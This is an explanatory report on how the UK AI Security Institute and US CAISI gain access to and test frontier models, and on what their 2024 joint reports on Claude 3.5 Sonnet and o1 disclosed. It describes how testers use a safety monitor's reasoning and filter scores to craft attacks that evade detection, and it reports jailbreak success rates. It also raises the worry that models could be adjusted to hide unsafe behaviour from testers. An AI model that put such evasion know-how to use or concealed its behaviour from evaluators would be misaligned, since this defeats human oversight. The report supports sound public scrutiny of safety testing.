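# How the UK and US government AI institutes vouch for what developers keep secret

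## What are the two institutes, and what would vouching for withheld information involve?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, often before public release. The developers of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually release each model with a system card, a document that reports the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Developers leave some safety-relevant material out of their system cards, and staff at the two institutes have seen part of it.

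Work on biological risks shows why this matters. In 2025 UK AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to red-team the companies' biosecurity safeguards, which means attacking them with permission to find weaknesses. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, reported in a single sentence that the testers had found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to a universal jailbreak, a single attack that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Beaumont described none of them, for an obvious reason. A working jailbreak is an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone do harm.

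A developer that writes a system card after an exercise like this faces the same constraint. It can report that government experts tested the safeguards and that its engineers fixed the faults, and it can leave out the attacks. Readers then cannot tell how serious the faults were, whether the fixes worked, or whether the developer cut a passage because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. The government testers know at least part of the answer, and the public depends on what they are able and willing to say.

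### The two bodies

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. In November 2023 the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, whose first parent department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI (DSIT, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and fraud.

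The parent department has changed too. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Prime Minister broke up DSIT in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. Four months later, the institute's website still had DSIT's name at the foot of its pages.

The UK's AI Security Institute has grown quickly. DSIT employed one AI researcher when the institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, and the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) said the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models.

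CAISI has had three names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, set it up as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following a directive from President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The new name changed the political emphasis, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same". Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, which uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. It remains part of NIST.

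The US center is much smaller than UK AISI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in the US, so the better-funded tester is outside their home country.

CAISI gets more done with its budget partly by working with partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed under a research agreement with CAISI. The government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 models on the questions and published the results.

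### What they cannot do

Neither institute is a regulator. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the UK institute would not determine regulation, designate any AI system as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. A developer may therefore release a model whatever UK AISI's testers find. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the US institute's functions, which include voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST lists no authority to approve or block a model.

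Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. When the UK institute was set up, DSIT acknowledged that the institute's research would depend on access and pointed to pledges from the leading companies. In July 2025, Clark, then AI minister, was asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. She answered that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by existing regulators (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Her successor, Kanishka Narayan, was a little more open to the idea, and would consider regulation to force testing before release if it proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports* from August 2026.

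Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote in mid-November that the UK institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share models and relied on their goodwill. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about the risks of AI at the end of that month, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), but he did not announce a requirement to accept it.

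Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, but Trump repealed it within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). ITPro mentions that the US has provisions for testing AI under military rules. If so, they belong to another part of government, because NIST's list for CAISI includes nothing like them.

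### Testing, reviewing and attesting

A government institute might do three different things with a developer's secrets, and much confusion comes from treating one as proof of another.

When an institute tests a model, its staff run their own experiments and produce their own evidence. The developer sometimes gives them a reduced-safeguard version, with refusals or filters removed, so that they can measure what the model is able to do. The need for independent evidence was the main reason for creating UK AISI. DSIT observed in 2023 that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies, where outsiders, including governments, could not verify the results. But testing a model does not reveal what the developer found in its own experiments, or whether its system card reports them fairly.

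Reviewing documents fills some of that gap. A reviewer might compare the full version of a safety report with the published version, from which the developer has cut passages. This can expose a misleading summary. Document review is weaker than testing in one respect, because the reviewer sees only what the developer wrote down and can't learn the results of experiments that the developer didn't run or record.

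Attestation is a public statement by someone who has seen withheld information that a stated claim about it is true. Withheld information here means safety-relevant material that a developer redacts or omits from its public documents. An expert who trusts the developer but has not seen the material cannot attest to it. An institute that announces a close working relationship with a company is not attesting, because it has made no claim about the material that could turn out to be false. An official who briefs ministers in private is not attesting either, because the briefing is not public.

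In the biosecurity case, testing produced the list of vulnerabilities. Review would mean reading the developer's records of what it fixed. The institute might then attest that it has seen the vulnerabilities the company left out of its system card, that the list is complete, and that none of the attacks still works on the released model. That would give readers important information without teaching them how to carry out any of the attacks.

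Such a statement is also much narrower than a verdict that the model is safe, so DSIT's refusal to let the institute give safety verdicts does not rule it out. DSIT suggested a related role, in which the institute would act as a "trusted intermediary" and pass information on responsibly, because competition law and intellectual property limit what firms can tell one another. It did not suggest that the institute might confirm to the public what a developer had left out.

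### Six steps from silence to confirmation

The following scale ranks public statements about government testing by how much a reader learns from them and who makes them.

0. Silence: nobody says publicly whether a test took place.
1. The fact that a test took place. UK AISI reported in May 2024 that it had run its tests on a frontier model before deployment, and gave neither the model's name nor the results.
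2. Findings with no model named. In the same report the institute said that the safeguards of publicly available models gave way to even basic jailbreaks. Beaumont's dozens of vulnerabilities also belong here, since he named the two developers but no model.
3. Findings on a named model, told by the developer, typically in a system card.
4. Findings on a named model, published by the institute. An example is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.
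5. Confirmation by the institute that a specific withheld passage is accurate and rightly withheld.

Naming a model is not enough to move a statement up the scale. In October 2026 Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, a new Google model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported no findings from him, so his statement is still at step 1.

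Steps 3 and 4 may concern the same finding, but they differ in who chooses the words. A developer writing its own system card can quote the reassuring parts of a tester's report and leave out the rest, and readers have no way to notice. When the institute publishes, its staff can at least include the awkward results alongside the reassuring ones, though an agreement with the developer may limit them.

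The scale ranks disclosure, not the quality of the testing. An institute can publish nothing after a thorough evaluation, or a long report after a quick one. An assessment can also rank high on the scale without involving any withheld information. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI could assess it without Z.ai's confidential documents. Even a detailed public assessment of such a model may reveal nothing about what a developer withholds.

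Testing alone can support a statement at any step up to 4, but to confirm a withheld passage at step 5, an institute must also have read it. It must then judge whether the passage is accurate and whether publishing it would do real harm. It can judge accuracy with some confidence if the passage describes the institute's own tests, and with less if it describes the developer's. A developer might cut an accurate passage only because it makes the developer look bad, and an institute that confirmed only the passage's accuracy would lend its credibility to the omission. Neither DSIT's founding paper nor NIST's list of functions provides for statements of this kind.

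### Five tests of independence

An attestation is credible only if the institute could have refused to give it or could have said the opposite. To judge whether it could, it helps to know who appoints and removes the institute's head, whom the head reports to, who sets the budget, who decides on publication, and who can withdraw access.

Appointment and removal matter because a head who can lose the job suddenly has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. This risk is real at CAISI. AP reported that its director was out within days of being hired in April 2026, that the replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. UK AISI had two directors in November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

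Whoever an institute reports to is likely to hear its findings first and may ask for changes. CAISI is formally part of NIST, but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a story in The Information from October 2026, described a plan for three of CAISI's senior officials to report to the White House's director of science and technology policy, Michael Kratsios, and its National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A month later, AP cited two unnamed former officials who described an informal request to report to a White House office. Some of those following the change told AP that it might bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would mute its findings.

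Britain has also moved its institute to the Cabinet Office, closer to the centre of government. A 2024 Tony Blair Institute report had recommended making it an independent arm's-length body, but not a regulator, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*.

Whoever sets an institute's budget can punish it without changing its reports. DSIT's founding paper promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, but only if the institute could show that it still needed the money. In the US, OpenAI had by August 2026 asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. Nothing in AP's report suggests that CAISI softened a finding in return, but a tester is in an awkward position when its budget depends partly on lobbying by the companies it tests.

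Whoever controls publication decides whether anything rises above step 0. On 30 November 2026, at Burnham's request, UK AISI published a letter in which its directors had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. A prime minister who can ask for publication may also be able to discourage it. CAISI, by contrast, had stopped publishing its reports, and from August members of Congress were asking why.

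Any developer can withdraw access, since the agreements are voluntary. A foreign government may also be able to cut off UK AISI's access. The Indian Express mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Narayan said in October that he was very confident of being able to test the latest generation, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

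## How do the institutes get access to unreleased models and confidential material?

Every test of an unreleased model depends on a voluntary agreement with the developer. Governments and companies have announced a series of these agreements since 2023 but have published few of the terms.

### The Bletchley commitments and the dispute of 2024

British ministers obtained their first promise of access before either institute existed. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced in June that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". His officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but had not negotiated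 what it would mean in practice.

The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run a copy of the model and study its inner workings, so companies guard them closely. TIME reported that the companies would not consider the request, partly because giving weights to one government would lead others to demand them. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and they privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They also believed that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing for the weights, since the institute could do nothing without access.

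More companies joined the promise in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The chair's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is public in full and names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Their leaders joined governments in recognising that it is important to work together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that models should be tested both before and after release. The statement does not commit any company to handing over a particular model, and it sets no date, form of access or testing period.

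Ministers described a firmer commitment. According to a statement on the UK Parliament website, the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, and the UK welcomed their commitments to let the new institute test models before deployment. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding.

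The two sides were soon at odds over what the companies had agreed to. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a February 2024 Financial Times report in which unnamed sources said the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. The sources also pointed out that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied on LinkedIn that the companies had agreed to let governments test models before release, and that the institute was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson added that ministers would expect developers to act before launch on any risks the testers found.

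That spring Politico reported that most of the companies had not kept their promises. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter summary of the story that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with UK AISI before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it.

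The developers' replies varied. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should only have to comply with American regulations. Sources at other companies worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to their releases. Readers of the newsletter debated whether the companies had broken a commitment. One commenter thought there was probably a verbal agreement, and another suspected that there was nothing beyond the Bletchley session.

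The Bletchley statement gives Meta's argument some support. Governments accepted a role in the external evaluation of models "developed within their countries", which for Meta means the United States. But they added, in a passage the British could cite, that this did not affect other governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens from models deployed in their countries.

UK AISI gave a more positive account in May 2024, reporting "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing. At that point it had disclosed only one such test, of an unnamed model. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch, which fits Politico's claim that only Google DeepMind was cooperating. Access improved during the year, and by December UK AISI had also tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and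 OpenAI's o1 before their release. Jack Clark's view seems to have changed too. In 2026 CEPA, a Washington think tank, quoted him calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

### The US agreements

NIST announced the first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the US institute would receive its major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that such memoranda are not legally binding. NIST summarised the two documents without reproducing them, and AI CERTs, a certification company, says their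 exact text is undisclosed.

CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, and had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identified the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic and described all of the agreements as voluntary. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI's expertise complemented the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

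The two announcements give some idea of what the renegotiation changed. In 2024 NIST wrote about research on safety risks and ways to mitigate them. In 2026 it emphasised national security, voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of international AI competition. Neither announcement includes the agreements' clauses, so an outsider cannot tell whether CAISI now has more access, less access or new limits on what it may publish. The White House had also withheld a voluntary testing framework that it finalised in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

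### The British arrangements

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deals with each developer separately. Its September 2025 post *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published the same month, refers to an agreement with each institute but does not set out the terms.

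The AI Security Institute announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. On 5 May 2026, it announced a partnership with Microsoft to work on evaluating dangerous capabilities, testing safeguards and making society more resilient. CAISI's agreement with Microsoft was announced the same day. The institute's list of posts up to October 2026 includes no similar announcement for Meta or xAI, although both were at Bletchley. Ministers have also signed economic agreements with some of the developers.

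The April 2024 memorandum between the two institutes covers sharing model access, according to the summary in the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, so in principle one institute's access can help the other. But a developer can still treat the two differently. Anthropic reportedly declined to give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before the September 2026 launch but gave similar US organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

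### A pre-deployment test, step by step

In October 2024, UK AISI described its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and developers have since added some details.

A test begins when the developer tells the institute that a model is coming. Neither the Bletchley statement nor NIST's two announcements set a minimum notice period, and the launch may be close, so the institute does much of its work before the model arrives. Staff write down the experiments, the scoring rules and the kinds of headline claims they expect to make. They also draft the report, and research directors and outside advisers comment on the plans. The institute calls this preregistration, a scientific term for fixing a method before seeing the data. It saves time and should also make it harder to adjust a test afterwards to get a convenient result. Staff settle the final prompts and technical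 setup only once they have access. They use one code name for the company and another for the exercise to keep information from spreading beyond the testing team.

The institute must also decide which models to test, and for what. In 2024 it chose models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and it suggested the computing power used in training as a rough guide, though it admitted that this could miss other risky systems. It looked at four areas:

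- help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks
- effects on people and society, such as manipulation
- the ability to act autonomously
- the strength of the safeguards

The institute described three tiers of testing, and how thoroughly it tests a model depends partly on the first results. The lightest tier is automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If these suggest a worrying increase in capability, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as devising new attacks and examining individual successes and failures. The most intensive tier takes several weeks. It includes full red-teaming by experts and sometimes an uplift study, which measures whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

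These times matter to anyone reading that a government institute tested a model before release. Ten days leaves time for automated tests and perhaps a little manual work, and the institute warned that automated tests have low accuracy and may not reveal the most a model can do. It also called the tiers an ideal that it had not yet reached. Short tests can still find weaknesses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that UK AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

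Testers usually reach the model by connecting to the developer's computers. British officials feared that company staff might watch the tests and then adjust a model so that it hid unsafe behaviour and passed. TIME described a compromise in which the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would not type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, said testers can work around that last restriction by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives detailed experimental advice about the first could do the same for the second.

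Rigorous testing requires more than a chat window. The AI Security Institute wanted a "helpful-only" version, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (give it some extra training). Testers need the public version to measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass, but if they had only that version, they could mistake a model with strong safeguards for an incapable one.

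The version an institute tests may also differ from the one the developer releases. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether the model would act against its users' intentions. In 2024 the institute was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and resemble the final one, but it did not yet know how to define or measure a close enough resemblance. Some work continues after release. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out tasks on a computer, to learn how the system worked. Its red-teamers then attacked the released version, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

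Feedback usually goes to the developer while it can still act on it. OpenAI described a cycle in mid-2025 in which UK AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again, with meetings about once a week. Anthropic reported daily contact with government testers during critical phases. However, the institute may not be able to tell the developer everything. In 2024 it was still working out how to disclose findings that touched on national security.

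Developers report their fixes to the institutes less formally. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Neither the Bletchley statement nor NIST's announcements require developers to explain what they changed.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. In late 2024 the AI Security Institute described developers as "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". Irving also gave TIME a scientific reason for caution, saying that evaluations are not yet good enough to rule out every risk. Testers therefore cannot certify that a model has no dangers beyond the ones they found.

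A developer may also keep a model from the public after testing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from general release because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. The Star reported that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive access for safety testing, and that the institute published its findings six days after the announcement. Most outside researchers could not repeat the tests.

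### What testers receive besides the model

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a list of what they had given government testers to help them attack safeguards. The table below uses "government testers", which is Anthropic's phrase or close to it, where the company did not say whether one institute or both received an item.

| Material | Recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models with safeguards reduced or removed | UK AISI, from OpenAI; government testers, from Anthropic; CAISI, from developers generally | OpenAI; Anthropic; NIST |
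| Safeguard prototypes before launch | UK AISI, from OpenAI; both institutes, from Anthropic | OpenAI; Anthropic |
| Details of how the safeguards work | UK AISI, from OpenAI; government testers, from Anthropic | OpenAI; Anthropic |
| Internal policies on forbidden content | UK AISI, from OpenAI (biological misuse); government testers, from Anthropic | OpenAI; Anthropic |
| Records of known vulnerabilities, and reports on safeguards | Government testers, from Anthropic | Anthropic |
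| A safety monitor's written reasoning | UK AISI, from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Live scores from the filters | Government testers, from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Tests with selected safeguards and account bans switched off | UK AISI, from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Model weights | Not supplied: the UK asked in 2023 and withdrew the request | TIME |
| Information on how developers train their models | Not supplied to UK AISI, as of May 2026 | The Star |

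Some of these items give testers a large advantage. Some safety monitors, which are separate models that check conversations for signs of misuse, write out their reasoning before reaching a verdict. A tester who can read that reasoning learns why the monitor caught one attack and can design the next to avoid detection. Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, give each text a score, and a tester who sees the scores can tell whether an attack is getting closer to working.

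OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI could find failures that malicious users would struggle to reach, because real attackers would have none of this help. The point is fair, though it also serves OpenAI's interests. An attack that took inside knowledge to discover may be easy to repeat once someone has described it, which is one reason to keep the details secret.

The evidence for these lists comes mainly from the companies that supplied the material. UK AISI confirmed in its September 2025 post that both companies had provided "non-public tooling and safeguard details", but it did not discuss the individual items. CAISI's statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), referred readers to the companies' blog posts. Outsiders cannot check whether a developer refused other requests and left them off its list.

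The lists also mostly cover defences against misuse. They would help a tester judge a developer's claim that its filters are hard to evade, but not a claim about what data it used in training or why the model behaves as it does. In 2024 UK AISI also wanted developers to share results from their internal evaluations, so that it could compare them with its own. Neither company's list explicitly mentions these results, though Anthropic's reports on safeguards may contain some.

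UK AISI's access has since extended to frontier AI companies' internal monitors, and in July 2026 it reported early lessons from red-teaming them. It may also ask for model weights again. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute lacked the expertise and infrastructure to study weights, but Irving said it would ask "more intensely" if it needed them.

### Classified testing and the TRAINS Taskforce

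Substitutes such as the harmless virus don't work for every test. Officials who want to know whether a model can reproduce a nuclear secret may have to compare its answers with the secret itself, and they cannot safely do that on a company's servers. That comparison requires a classified environment, which is a computer system or facility that the government has approved for secret material. In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum instructing the US institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) on classified evaluations, according to TIME.

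NIST wrote in May 2026 that CAISI's agreements "support testing in classified environments", but did not explain how the models get there. Running a model on a government's secure machines would normally mean copying the weights onto them, which the companies refused to allow in Britain in 2023. Developers could instead run the model themselves in a facility with the right clearance. The agreements are unpublished, so it is unclear which arrangement CAISI uses, or how often it runs classified tests, if it does.

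Other parts of the US government take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The US institute set it up on 20 November 2024 and, according to SIIA, a software industry association, chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) says the members include the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Ten national laboratories joined, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

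The taskforce's members bring knowledge that a small standards body would struggle to build alone. MeriTalk listed the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, among others. By May 2026, evaluators from across government could join CAISI's tests, and they regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. Some of the people best placed to judge a dangerous finding may therefore work for the NSA or a weapons laboratory, where secrecy is routine.

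## What did the joint test reports of 2024 disclose?

The two institutes have published two joint reports on named models that they tested before release, one on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1, both in late 2024. Newer models have since overtaken these two, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The reports still show how much government testers were willing to tell the public about an unreleased model.

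CAISI appears in both reports as US AISI, its name at the time. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the Sonnet report, *Joint Pre-Deployment Test: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes had never shared results from parallel tests of this kind. The institutes published the o1 report, *Joint Pre-Deployment Test: OpenAI o1* (2024), on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. Each developer had received the initial findings before the launch.

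The public would have known very little about the o1 test without the institutes' joint report. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned in one sentence that the institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model" and that the card did not include their evaluations.

### The models and the time available

Neither report gives the number of days the testers had, and both refer only to a "limited period of access". UK AISI wrote that time constraints prevented it from assessing the upper limit of o1's capabilities. Staff also had to run the full set of o1 tests twice after finding bugs. UK AISI judged that o1 could probably warn users when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise them on how to avoid that, because it had found that an older model, o1-preview, could do so.

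It is also hard to tell exactly which models the institutes tested. The Sonnet report identifies the model by the label that Anthropic's paying customers used, but its disclaimer calls it a pre-deployment version and warns that an updated version might give different results.

The gap between the tested and public versions was wider for o1. The institutes tested an early version that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one. The early version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adapted their own software to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many tests, and said the report "makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1". People who used o1 in December 2024 therefore could not assume that the scores applied to the version they were using.

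### What each institute measured

Both reports cover biology, cyber security, and software and AI development. The Sonnet report also covers safeguards. For comparison, the institutes ran many of the same tests on models already public: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o and, in the o1 report, the upgraded Sonnet.

In biology, CAISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It chose five of the eight categories, which contain 1,166 questions on DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, figures and tables. The human experts who set the baseline had used software on the sequence and cloning questions, so CAISI gave the models software for those too.

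The upgraded Sonnet scored well below the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about level with them on tables and slightly above them on sequences. OpenAI's o1 seemed to match the experts only on tables, though it also reached their level on cloning when CAISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. When CAISI rewrote some of the sequence questions so that models had to supply an answer rather than choose one, scores generally fell, which suggests that the listed options had been giving the models some help. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379.

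For cyber security, both institutes used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must work through a simulated computer system to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI ran Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private, and sorted them by the skill they required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Few of the tasks were above apprentice level.

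To test AI development, CAISI used MLAgentBench, which measures how well a model can improve the quality or speed of another machine-learning model. A score of 0% means no improvement over a simple starting point, and 100% generally means matching the best human result. UK AISI used its own mix of software and reasoning tasks, many adapted from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

The table gives the main scores outside biology, whose results CAISI mostly presented as charts. Each cell gives the tested model's score first, then the best comparison model's.

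| Test | Institute | Sonnet report | o1 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved at least once in 10 attempts | CAISI | 32.5%; 35% | 45.0% ± 8.0; 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Non-expert cyber tasks, at least once in 10 | UK AISI | 90%; 82% | 79%; 90% |
| Apprentice cyber tasks, at least once in 10 | UK AISI | 36%; 29% | 36% or 46%; 46% |
| MLAgentBench, average attempt | CAISI | 57.3% ± 7.3; 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0; 48.7% ± 6.9 |
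| Software engineering, average attempt | UK AISI | 66%; 64% | 50%; 67% |
| General reasoning, average attempt | UK AISI | 47%; 35% | 57%; 58% |

The ± figures are standard errors, which estimate how much an average might have differed if the testers had drawn a different sample of similar tasks. Where an average in the table has none, the institutes either showed the error only as a bar on a chart or did not report it.

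Most of the differences are too small to mean much. On Cybench, the error ranges for OpenAI's o1 and its best rival overlap, but the results for individual challenges are more informative than the averages. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that no other model solved. It was therefore probably better at this kind of problem, though no model in either report solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

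The clearest results concern the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards. CAISI sent it harmful requests and used another AI model to grade each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers received a 1. With each of the four jailbreaks CAISI reported, at least half received a 4 or 5.

UK AISI reused, unchanged, a jailbreak it had written for the earlier Sonnet. With it, the new model complied with 77.8% of one set of harmful requests on the first try, and with 97.8% at least once in five tries. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, so the testers also applied this one to difficult but harmless science questions. Accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions, and noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other public systems.

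### Why the scores are not interchangeable

The reports were joint, but each institute designed and ran its own tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the official summary, calls them "separate but complementary tests". The institutes worked together on methods and interpretation, and one of CAISI's four jailbreaks was the one that UK AISI had written for the earlier Sonnet.

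The two institutes had different strengths. CAISI brought in specialists from other US government agencies. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says that the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. UK AISI contributed more private tasks, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

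This division of labour covers more ground than running the same test twice, but it means neither institute confirmed the other's numbers. For example, CAISI's 45% for o1 and UK AISI's 79% are both success rates on hacking challenges. The British figure is higher because it covers only the easiest level of UK AISI's tasks, so the gap is not evidence that UK AISI found o1 more dangerous.

The institutes did run identical tests in a separate exercise that autumn. They and Singapore's institute ran three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that was already available. NIST said the aim was to learn how to test jointly, and that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new.

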